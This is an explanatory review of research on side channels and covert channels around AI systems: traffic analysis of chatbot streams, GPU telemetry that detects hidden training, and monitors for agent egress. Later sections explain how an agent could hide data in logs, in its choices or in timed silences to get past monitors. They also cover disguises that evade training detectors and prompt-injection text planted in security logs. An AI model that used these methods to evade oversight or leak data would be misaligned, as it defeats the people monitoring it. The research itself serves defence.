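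Sending tokens in groups obscures the length of each one, but the packet's size can still reveal how many tokens it holds and their combined length. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API, where each token came with 264 bytes of other data. Three tokens would come with 792 bytes of that data, leaving 12 bytes for text, so the packet held three tokens with a total of 12 characters.

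The observer also needs to know which model is answering, because models split words differently. DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into pieces of five and seven letters, while GPT splits it into two, three and seven. But the traffic itself can reveal the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and found that each model's traffic had its own pattern. Rewording the prompts weakened the patterns but didn't remove them. Someone on the network might therefore work out which model a router chose without seeing any logs, though Chen didn't test this.

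The timing of a model's response can also reveal what a user asked. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger bursts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, tested whether these bursts show which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the models were set to vary their answers, the attack identified the correct prompt 24% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for guessing.

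### From token lengths to topics

In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct chatbots' answers. They trained a language model to write plausible sentences that fitted an observed sequence of lengths, according to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded by adding a random amount of text to each token's message. The attack also depended on knowing how many tokens each packet held, and it stopped working on services that began to vary this number.

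McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to recognise the topic of a conversation without recovering its words, which is easier and still possible after such changes. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers and tested them on phrasings they had held back.

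They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if precision stays high as the classifier finds more of the target conversations. Random guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest scores were 71% for Amazon's Nova Lite, 77% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and 78% for Nova Pro. Packet sizes alone, without timings, were usually enough.

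About half of the test conversations were about money laundering, far more than is realistic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a network where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision when the classifier finds 5% to 20% of the target conversations. For eight of those models, precision stayed at 100% even when the classifier found half of the target conversations.

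The test was too small to support these figures, as was the one behind Lermen and colleagues' estimate for rare matches on Reddit. The projected numbers are consistent with a test that included about 2,340 unrelated questions. At that size, if the classifier finds half of the targets, a single false alarm lowers the projected precision from 100% to about 10%, and the results for several models show exactly that drop.

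The topic was also narrow. Most of the 100 questions ask in different words whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers were probably very similar. They are easier to distinguish from answers about rainbows and coding courses than from answers about tax evasion. On the other hand, the attack improved with more training data, and McDonald and Bar Or didn't use longer conversations or several conversations by the same person, both of which would give an observer more data.

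### Recovering the conversation itself

Zhang and colleagues, who built NetEcho, tried to recover questions and answers in full. They first tested how much the traffic revealed about the topic in different types of service, using medical and legal questions with ten possible labels each. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Tokens per packet | Medical topic correct | Legal topic correct |
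|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own website | 1 | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1 to 3 | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's API | about 2 | 73% | 81% |
| Another company's website, using a GPT model | 1 | 92% | 89% |
| A simulated website whose model supplier pads its traffic | 1 | 92% | 90% |

The last two rows show a gap in the industry's defences. A model supplier can group or pad the tokens it sends to the company that runs a website, but that company's server unpacks them and streams the words to the visitor's browser one at a time, in its own format. The traffic on the café's Wi-Fi therefore lacks the supplier's protection. Of the seven types of service that Zhang and colleagues examined, only the suppliers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had full protection.

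To recover text, NetEcho first sends thousands of questions to the service the victim used and stores the resulting traffic. It then finds the stored conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. A language model writes an answer on the same subject as those conversations, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the question. NetEcho sends this guess to the service, checks whether the traffic matches the victim's more closely than before, and repeats the process up to three times.

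The attack succeeded in 95% of cases on average by the team's measure, but that measure is lenient because a success needed only 50% similarity, averaged over the question and the answer. The medical questions were also so alike that the closest stored ones already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, while the full attack scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

The legal questions were a harder test, and their score rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. NetEcho did better on legal answers, where letter-by-letter similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.94 in the best case, though only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API. The attack is therefore most dangerous for services where many users fill in nearly the same form, such as a symptom checker, and where an attacker can easily collect examples.

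### Recognising agents and the people who use them

An AI agent that searches the web, runs code or draws pictures leaves a more varied traffic pattern than a chatbot. For instance, an image-making agent sends a short text, pauses, and then transfers a large file. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called AgentPrint on such patterns. It identified which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7% accuracy, and which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing with 94.1% accuracy.

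The team then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used, since a programmer and a doctor need different tools. They sorted occupations into 12 categories and counted a success if the right category was among the top three guesses. AgentPrint succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations.

Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but always guessing the three most common categories might do better, so the gain over a fair baseline is unclear. In a trial with 49 real people, the success rate was 69.1%. That trial used participants' preferences among agents, so it tested how well occupation can be inferred from agents more than how well real traffic can be read.

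Nearly all of these experiments used small, specialised programs to read the metadata. Chen's attacker adds up a few probabilities. AgentPrint is a small neural network, and NetEcho's topic classifier took about ten minutes to train on one gaming graphics card. Only NetEcho's text recovery relied on large language models. An attacker therefore doesn't need a highly capable model to read this metadata, but does need examples from the same service to train on. None of the studies tested whether a general-purpose model could read the traffic without such examples, or whether an agent could collect them and train a classifier by itself.

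### Padding, grouping and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds text of varying length to each message. Grouping sends several tokens together. Fake packets, sent at random moments, hide which packets contain words. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. They chose this model because the attack worked well on it and the defences were relatively weak.

| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it |
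|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The defenses worked better for some models than others. Adding fake packets cut the score of a size-based attack on Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72%, but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, but the attack still scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time.

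Padding doesn't change packet timings, and the random amounts it adds partly cancel out over a long answer. McDonald and Bar Or still think padding probably makes current attacks impractical. This is plausible because a few more false alarms matter a great deal when the target topic is rare, but they didn't estimate how attacks on padded traffic would perform on a realistic network. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would protect better, but it would increase traffic and slow down answers.

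McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined, and several never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably more for convenience than for privacy.

The two papers differ on how widely the fixes have been adopted. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to streamed answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues know of no company except Cloudflare that claims to pad its API. The two teams may have checked at different times. The Whisper Leak attack results for all 28 models predate the fixes, so they don't show how exposed those services are today.

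### Whether ordinary traffic logs keep the signal

These attacks use packet captures, which record every packet. Few organisations keep such captures for long. Organisations more often keep flow logs, which summarise each connection in one line, like the clinic's traffic record. A flow log omits the sequence of packet sizes and delays that Whisper Leak's classifiers learned from, and one line may combine several questions sent over the same connection. None of these studies tested flow logs, so what such logs reveal can only be inferred from results on other data.

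The totals probably still carry some information. In Chen's data, message length alone gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for sexual and harassment requests, and the number of bytes sent roughly measures length. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack, *Time Will Tell* (2024), that used total response time to infer which language a model was translating into. However, length revealed almost nothing about who often asked medical questions, and a total covering several exchanges would reveal less.

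AgentPrint offers the closest evidence. It used only the number of packets and bytes in short, fixed intervals, not the sizes of individual packets. Some monitoring tools could record traffic in this detail, but a standard flow log would combine AgentPrint's series of measurements into one total. It would reduce an image-making agent's pause and large transfer to a single byte count.

The address in a flow log may reveal more than the amount of data. If an employee regularly connects to a service that only diagnoses diseases, the address is enough to guess the subject without analysing packet sizes.

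The address doesn't always identify the service, though. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for unapproved AI agents on office computers and found that many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites. Their detector could name the service only while the computer still had the name lookup cached, which was for one to five minutes. An organisation that also keeps its name server's query log could match it to the flow log by time and identify the service long afterwards.

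## What do hardware measurements reveal about the work a machine is doing?

Monitoring tools can record a computer's power use, temperature and memory use even when it exchanges no data with the outside world. These metrics depend on what the machine is computing, so they can act as a side channel, revealing information about its work even though they contain no words, names or addresses. Most recent research on this measures GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

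### Why computation shows up in power and heat

A chip computes by switching transistors. Each switch uses a little energy, so a program that keeps more of the chip busy draws more power. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the temperature rises too, though more slowly. Memory use shows how much data the program has loaded. Clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes per second, drops when the chip is idle or too hot.

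AI hardware does two main kinds of work, inference and training. In inference, a finished model reads an input and produces an output. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each training step starts with a forward pass, which resembles inference. A backward pass then works out how each weight should change, and an update changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and its power draw dips. These dips repeat with each training step, a regular pattern that inference lacks.

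### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether standard monitoring data shows this difference. The study read nine counters on NVIDIA GPUs once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the GPU down.

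The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the largest data-centre chips. It includes 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier computes 166 statistics from a short window of readings, including how regularly the power rises and falls, and uses a vote among hundreds of decision trees to classify the work.

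With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Always answering "training" would have been right about 54% of the time.

The level of activity isn't enough to identify training, so the classifier needs the rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari separately tested 286 configurations that involved no training, and 35% of them had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training.

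The 98.2% is for new runs of mostly familiar programs on familiar hardware. Results varied much more when the classifier met something new.

| What was new to the classifier | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| An ordinary program | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model, after training on the other eight | at least 99.4% |
| A data-centre GPU, after training on one other data-centre GPU | above 90% |
| A data-centre GPU, after training on one consumer GPU | often below 50% |
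| A way of disguising training | 92.2% on average |
| A disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% to 87% |

Someone with data from only one consumer GPU could do worse than a coin toss on data-centre hardware. Using data from eight GPU models nearly eliminated the problem, though probably partly because the same programs had run on several GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises that make training look like other work. In each of five rounds, they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier with examples. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. When they left one family out of the training data, the classifier still caught more than 90% of that family's runs in 15 of the 20 cases. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better. This result matters most for regulators because large models need many GPUs, but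 the tests used at most eight GPUs and no specially written low-level code.

### How often an alarm would be right

Across all the data, the classifier flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If a cloud company checked one window from each of 10,000 jobs, and 1% of the jobs were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training jobs and about 303 of the 9,900 others. Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms would be right. If half of the jobs were training, as in the experiment, 97% of the alarms would be right.

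At the 1% base rate, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be right. Checking each job several times would help, except with inference programs that look like training every time. So an alarm is useful for choosing which jobs to inspect, but it is weak evidence against any particular customer.

### Measuring from outside the machine

The nine counters reach the monitor through software, so whoever controls the machine could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the machine's own software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and taking 10 million readings a second.

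One study recorded 930 five-second hardware traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Always choosing the most common class would have scored 55%. The very high sampling rate was largely unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings.

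Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69% in the examples they list. They tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It still caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the update raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%. They had set the rule so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it did cause extra false alarms, which would matter if training were rare.

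The experiment's conditions also favoured the classifier. Each program ran in a continuous loop, and every ordinary training trace contained at least one complete update. The inference traces covered only the time spent reading a prompt, not the time spent writing an answer word by word, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, so it isn't known how well the classifier would work on another.

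### Identifying which model is running

Power and temperature can also reveal what kind of model a GPU is running. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a cloud company that divides one GPU among several customers. The customers have separate memory and processing but share the chip's physical sensors. A customer with an ordinary account may therefore be able to read the power and temperature of the whole chip, including the effects of other customers' work.

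The measurements depend on the model's design. The translation models in the experiment produce one word at a time, and each new word requires a little more computation than the last, so the power trace looks like a staircase. Models with more layers (successive stages of processing) draw more power, and their traces have more steps.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 120-second traces at about seven readings a second while known models ran on a data-centre GPU. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. It identified the model family, such as Google's T5, with an average accuracy of 89% for eight language models and about 85% for eight vision models. Average accuracy for language models stayed at about 89% when other programs ran on the GPU at the same time.

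Half of the language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right about half the time. The classifier also distinguished models within a family perfectly, but each test offered only a few known models, and one family had just two. The paper describes this as predicting the number of layers or attention heads (parallel parts within a layer). The result shows that an observer can recognise a model from a short list, but not that they can work out the design of one they have never recorded.

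Recognizing the model is enough to harm a company that keeps its choice of model secret. Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the leaked design details to build substitute vision models, then used the substitutes to find altered images that the originals would misclassify. This worked about 93% of the time, but they report no comparison with substitutes of a different design, so it is unclear how much the leaked details helped.

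### Whether a GPU's activity reveals the prompt

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The choice depends on the token and its context, so each expert's workload depends on what the user wrote.

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware measurements to look for harmful prompts without reading them. As a model processes a prompt, RouteScan counts the GPU threads (small units of parallel work) that run for each expert. This gives the total number of tokens each expert processed, but not which tokens or in what order. Counting the threads requires a profiler, a tool for examining programs in detail, so the ordinary once-a-second counters wouldn't be enough.

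Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of GPU. They made harmless versions of harmful prompts by replacing only the dangerous words, so that RouteScan couldn't rely on sentence structure. On prompt collections it hadn't been trained on, its AUC ranged from 0.92 to nearly 1.00. With a fixed threshold, it classified between 85% and 98% of the prompts correctly. About half of the test prompts were harmful, a much larger share than a real service would receive.

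They then tested whether the same counts would expose private details. They generated medical prompts from synthetic clinical notes and had an attacker try to reconstruct each prompt from its counts. The reconstructions shared few words with the original prompts, with an overlap score of 0.16 out of 1. None contained a correct name, date, age, clinical value or other exact sensitive detail. A language model also checked 54 reconstructions for private facts restated in different words and found none.

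The attacker could still infer something about the illness. Lv and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect three general facts, and tested them on both familiar and new kinds of medical request.

| Fact about the prompt | Share of prompts | AUC, familiar requests | AUC, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness is recent or acute | 71% | 0.710 | 0.429 |
| The illness is severe | 70% | 0.765 | 0.448 |
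| The illness is related to cancer | 31% | 0.725 | 0.746 |

The signals for recent and severe illness disappeared on new kinds of request, so those classifiers had probably learned to recognise the type of request instead of the illness. The cancer signal remained, and when that classifier's confidence about a new request was at least 90%, its prediction was right 52% of the time, compared with a base rate of 31%. This is too weak to diagnose anyone from one prompt, but an observer with many prompts from the same person might learn more.

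The failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the counts are safe. The paper doesn't describe the attacking model or how much data it trained on, so a reader can't tell whether the attack was a strong attempt. The sample was also so small that an attack with a 5% success rate would have about a 1 in 16 chance of failing all 54 times.

An earlier attack shows how much the attacker's auxiliary knowledge matters. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the later paper, used the same kind of expert totals and reports 99.8% success in inferring patients' private inputs from health-related prompts. The prompts followed known templates, so the attacker only had to infer the illness, which is much easier than reconstructing free text. Illnesses are also easier to tell apart the more they differ. Of the 1,664 experts in one model, 353 behaved measurably differently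 for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 did for liver cancer and colon cancer.

More detailed records reveal far more. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assumed an attacker has the exact list of experts chosen for each token, in order. They used gpt-oss-20b, which Lv and colleagues also tested, and 32-token passages. A simple neural network that examined the record one token at a time recovered 63.1% of the tokens. A larger one that examined the record for the whole passage recovered 91.2%, after training on 100 million tokens.

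RouteScan's totals contain less information because adding up the tokens discards their order, so the two results don't conflict. But the improvement from 63.1% to 91.2% came entirely from a better method of reading the data, and nobody has published a similarly strong attack on the totals. Totals also hide less when the prompt is shorter, and for a one-token prompt they are the same as the detailed record.

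### Whether AI agents can build the classifiers

Specialists designed all of these classifiers. If an AI agent could do this work, far more people could use hardware measurements to spy on a machine. *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis* (Waligóra, 2025) is an early sign that one might. Waligóra had GPT-4 write and run attacks that recover encryption keys from power use or timing. GPT-4 needed some help, but Waligóra argues that someone without expertise could supply it.

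*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of whether agents can do this for ordinary system measurements. Its system, SCAgent, looks for signals on iPhones that an app can read in the background without the user's permission. Gemini 3 Pro read system documentation and proposed 80 signals, such as the amount of free disk space or the time the GPU takes to finish a small task. A checking stage passed 39 of them and rejected 30 that revealed too little, 10 that were impossible under the phone's rules, and 1 duplicate. The model then picked the most useful signals, and a fixed program classified the recordings.

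SCAgent had to identify which of 100 apps someone had opened, or which of 100 websites they had visited. The table compares it with the best earlier attack, for which experts chose the signals with some help from keyword searches.

| Method | Apps identified | Websites identified |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| The earlier attack's signals with SCAgent's classifier | 97.8% | 93.6% |
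| SCAgent, all signals | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| SCAgent, only newly found signals | 95.0% | 90.1% |

For apps, nearly all the improvement came from the classifier, which the researchers had designed. The improvement on websites came from the agent's choice of signals. SCAgent therefore shows that an agent can find good signals, but not that it can design the whole attack. People also had to arrange the collection of labelled recordings, usually 50 for each app or website.

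Free disk space alone identified 93.1% of the apps, because each app writes temporary files in its own pattern. Servers also report free disk space, but monitoring systems usually collect it far less often than SCAgent did and would probably miss most of the pattern. In a period-tracking app, SCAgent identified which of six actions a user had taken, such as turning on pregnancy tracking, with 97% accuracy.

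Agents have gone further in testing encryption devices, where the methods are well documented. In *SCA-GPT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one plain-language instruction to ask an agent for a complete assessment of whether a device leaks its secrets. The agent could use specialised tools and a knowledge base drawn from 155 documents. With three models, it succeeded in 88% to 95% of attempts on 13 sets of real measurements, in about four minutes each. An agent without the tools and the knowledge base never succeeded.

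*uGen* (2026) describes a similar pattern for attacks that exploit the inner workings of processors. Language models made recurring errors when they wrote the attack code on their own, and expert notes helped them avoid these. Agents can also change their approach when a method fails. *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that measured the power use of an encryption chip. When the standard analysis found almost no signal, the agent switched to another method and found one about three times as strong.

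Specialist skill therefore still matters, but experts can supply it once, as tools and notes that others can reuse within minutes. There seems to be no published test of whether a general-purpose agent can build a classifier from raw GPU measurements without a prepared method. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so an agent without expert tools might now do better than zero.

### Oversight and confidentiality

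Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to help governments enforce rules on AI. Several proposals would restrict very large training runs or require developers to report them, and inspectors would need a way to detect unreported runs. The same kind of data can also protect a GPU's owner. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a program's GPU activity with recordings of normal runs to detect whether an attacker has tampered with the program.

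Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving because they don't give access to a model's weights, its training data or the programs that run it. However, a reader can still infer private information from the counters. Chaudhuri and colleagues recognised a model from just two of the nine, power and temperature, although they read them seven times a second. An inspector who collects the counters to check for training might therefore learn which model a company is using. Similarly, an auditor who receives RouteScan's counts to look for harmful prompts also receives weak evidence about who is asking about cancer.

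When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that customers with sensitive work should turn this telemetry off. Almusaddar and colleagues note that GPU owners often disable the more detailed performance counters for the same reason. Turning the counters off protects a company from other customers but also removes the data an inspector would need.

A compromise would be to run the classifier beside the GPU and send the inspector only its yes-or-no answer. The inspector would learn much less about the company's work, but would have to trust a classifier running on the company's own machine. Rahman and Tajdari propose hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signatures on the data it sends, and a check that nobody has replaced the classifier, which would make the answer easier to trust.

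## How can logs carry hidden messages?

In a covert channel, a sender deliberately varies something that gets recorded, and a receiver who knows the code reads the message from the record. This differs from recognising an AI model from a GPU's temperature, where nobody intends to send the observer information.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and tries to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can encode data in the bill that its owner receives. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike errors in the program's work, which show up in its results.

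Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is. Security engineers now also apply it to shared storage.

Noise is a weaker defence when there is a sender. Suppose the clinic adds noise to the durations in its traces, so that they reveal less about the length of each patient's medical history. An observer can use only the information that remains, but a sender can repeat a message or add redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. The noise slows the message, but Lampson pointed out that a message can get through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, provided that the effect isn't zero.

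### Storage, timing and selection channels

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers (reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*), covers two types of covert channel. In a storage channel, one program writes something that another can read, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource, and another notices the change in response times.

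A program can hide a message in a log through what it records or when it records it. AI agents can also use a selection channel, because they often choose between equally good options. The message lies in which option the agent picks, such as one of several accurate summaries. An inspector who checks each summary finds nothing wrong with it.

Logs suit all three types. Nearly every program, even one that is not allowed to use the network, writes logs so that engineers can see its faults. Logs also cross security boundaries when a collector copies them from restricted machines to a central store or an outside monitoring company, where many more people can read them.

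Organisations also keep logs, so the sender and the receiver don't have to be active at the same time. The military rules quoted in the Orange Book required an audit trail of every file that a program opened, closed, created or destroyed, and contractors had to keep it for a full inspection cycle. A program that could only open files could therefore still leave marks in a record that nobody was allowed to delete.

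### How much a log can carry

If a record can take any of N equally plausible forms, choosing one conveys log₂ N bits. With 16 forms, each record carries 4 bits, so a program could pass on a 256-bit encryption key in 64 records. The table shows how two controls would slow this down.

| Controls | Bits per record | Records for a 256-bit key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 16 forms, one record a second | 4 | 64 | About 1 minute |
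| A fixed format that leaves 2 forms | 1 | 256 | About 4 minutes |
| The same format and at most one record a minute | 1 | 256 | About 4¼ hours |

The order and timing of records can also carry a hidden message. Ten different records can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so their order alone can encode almost 22 bits. The system can remove any message hidden in the order or exact times by collecting records into batches, sorting each batch by a fixed rule and giving the whole batch one timestamp, but engineers then lose the exact times too.

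A record can carry the full log₂ N bits only if its N forms are also equally plausible. Suppose a record has two forms and 90% of ordinary records take the first. A sender can pass only about 0.47 bits per record while keeping to those proportions, and departing from them changes a statistic that an administrator can monitor.

### The thresholds of 1985

The Orange Book uses bandwidth as a guide to which channels matter. It counts anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It rates channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since removing them could slow the whole system. Where possible, administrators should be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

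| Rate | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send a page of 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | Almost 7 hours |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | About 43 minutes | Almost 3 days |

These thresholds protect large files well, since a terabyte would take more than 250,000 years to send at 1 bit per second. They are much less effective for keys, which are short and may open far more data than anyone could send through the channel. An organisation setting a limit today would do better to base it on the size of the smallest secret the program can reach and how often it replaces that secret.

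### Checking what an agent sends

The usual checks on an AI agent's outgoing messages cover the destination and any recognisable secrets, such as passwords. Neither check catches an ordinary-looking message to a permitted address with data hidden in it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a monitor that Metere's own company, Enclawed, made to catch such messages.

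The monitor is designed for cases where an attacker already controls the agent but not the system it runs on. All outgoing text passes through one point, where the monitor puts it into a standard form, estimates how much hidden data it could hold, rewrites features that could carry a code and controls when it leaves. Each destination has a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. Once the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

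Metere built working senders and receivers for a range of hiding methods and passed random secrets through the monitor. The score was the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered. This is better than measuring the share of bits the receiver gets right, because a receiver that only guesses rarely scores exactly 50% in a small test.

By default, the monitor makes only changes that leave the visible message intact, and just logs anything else it flags. This cut the capacity of the text methods by an average of 60.2%, though a different mix of methods would change the average. Of the nine content-hiding methods the paper lists, five could no longer carry any hidden data, while four kept their full capacity even though the monitor flagged them every time. Enforcing every stage cut capacity by 100% for all nine and for a timing channel. Rounding the times at which messages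 were sent had left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Closing it required sending messages at a fixed pace, which delays them.

The 100% applies only to the methods that Metere built, and an attacker could look for one the monitor doesn't cover. The monitor also couldn't fully block one of the image channels, which uses a property of the whole picture. Holding that property constant would ruin the picture, so the monitor rounds it to eight levels, which still lets through 3 bits per picture.

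Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which agents can't open files or network connections themselves. An agent would declare in advance what its task needs, then ask the system to carry out specific permitted actions. The system would send requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to a standard size, require templates for sensitive output and limit the rate. Zhao and colleagues accept that some capacity for hidden messages would remain, but they present only a design and report no measurements, so the amount is unknown.

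An agent can pass on one bit by choosing whether to send a message or stay silent, as Metere also notes. With one such choice an hour, it could pass on a 256-bit key in less than 11 days. Filler messages can hide the silences, but they add traffic, and Metere's monitor leaves them off by default.

The other reason applies especially to logs, which help engineers find faults only if a program's actions can change them, and those changes can also carry a message. AgenticOS would record every request in an audit log, so an agent that can choose between permitted requests could also choose part of what the log contains. Lampson had already suggested limiting a channel's capacity as an easier alternative to closing it.

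### What an agent's web requests reveal

An agent's choices can also reveal its task when nobody intends to send a message. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can infer a user's private instructions to an agent from the pages the agent requests. They call this a behavioural covert channel, but it is closer to a side channel that the site's owner provokes, because the agent isn't trying to communicate with the site. An agent follows the links that best fit its task, so each choice among N links reveals up to log₂ N bits about that task.

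Liang and colleagues gave four agents, each run with three different models, 500 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and 378 turns of conversation with invented users. The site recovered the main concepts in the forum questions with an F1 score of 0.89, and facts about the users with a score of 0.80. The first score excludes the 6% of attempts in which the site received no usable requests. In a check with one agent, replacing its real choices with random ones cut the concept score from about 0.8 to 0.1, so the site's results depended on the agent's behaviour and were not just good guesses.

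The test used a saved copy of part of the web, with links to the site planted in pages that agents were likely to visit. It therefore measures what a site could learn from the agents that reach it, but not how often agents would do so.

Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03. They check for planted instructions, sensitive content in outgoing data or actions that don't fit the task, and following a relevant link involves none of these. Liang and colleagues' defence downloads everything a page links to and lets the agent choose among the local copies. It cut both scores to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page downloads. The site still recovered 91% of the concepts in the forum questions, but only 29% of the concepts on its list were correct.

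A company that logs its agents' web requests has similar evidence of what its staff have been asking the agents. It sees requests to every site instead of one, though it didn't design the choices.

### Instructions planted in logs

An outsider can also use a log to send instructions to a language model that reads it, as a visitor to the clinic's website could. This attack is called prompt injection. Error messages can carry the instructions too, because programs often copy the input that caused an error into the log. Annamalai and colleagues used prompt injection against Clio in the conversations they planted.

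Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested hidden messages in security logs. They generated logs of attacks and of ordinary activity, and added one of four kinds of planted text to the logs of each attack. GPT-4o mini then labelled each event, summarised it or recommended a response. The planted text succeeded if the model labelled the attack harmless, left it out of the summary or recommended doing nothing. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average success rate over the four kinds of text, and the second is the rate for the most successful kind.

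| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21%, 68% | 38%, 96% | 21%, 39% |
| Mark log text as untrusted data | 8%, 17% | 31%, 75% | 13%, 37% |
| Mark it and remove suspicious phrases | 11%, 22% | 19%, 35% | 9%, 21% |
| Mark it and allow only fixed answers | 12%, 33% | 16%, 38% | 8%, 20% |

Across all three tasks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the risk because they include two of the four kinds of text that rarely or never worked, which an attacker wouldn't use. The most successful kind still corrupted 38% of summaries under the defence with the best average. Removing suspicious phrases worked about as well against that kind of text.

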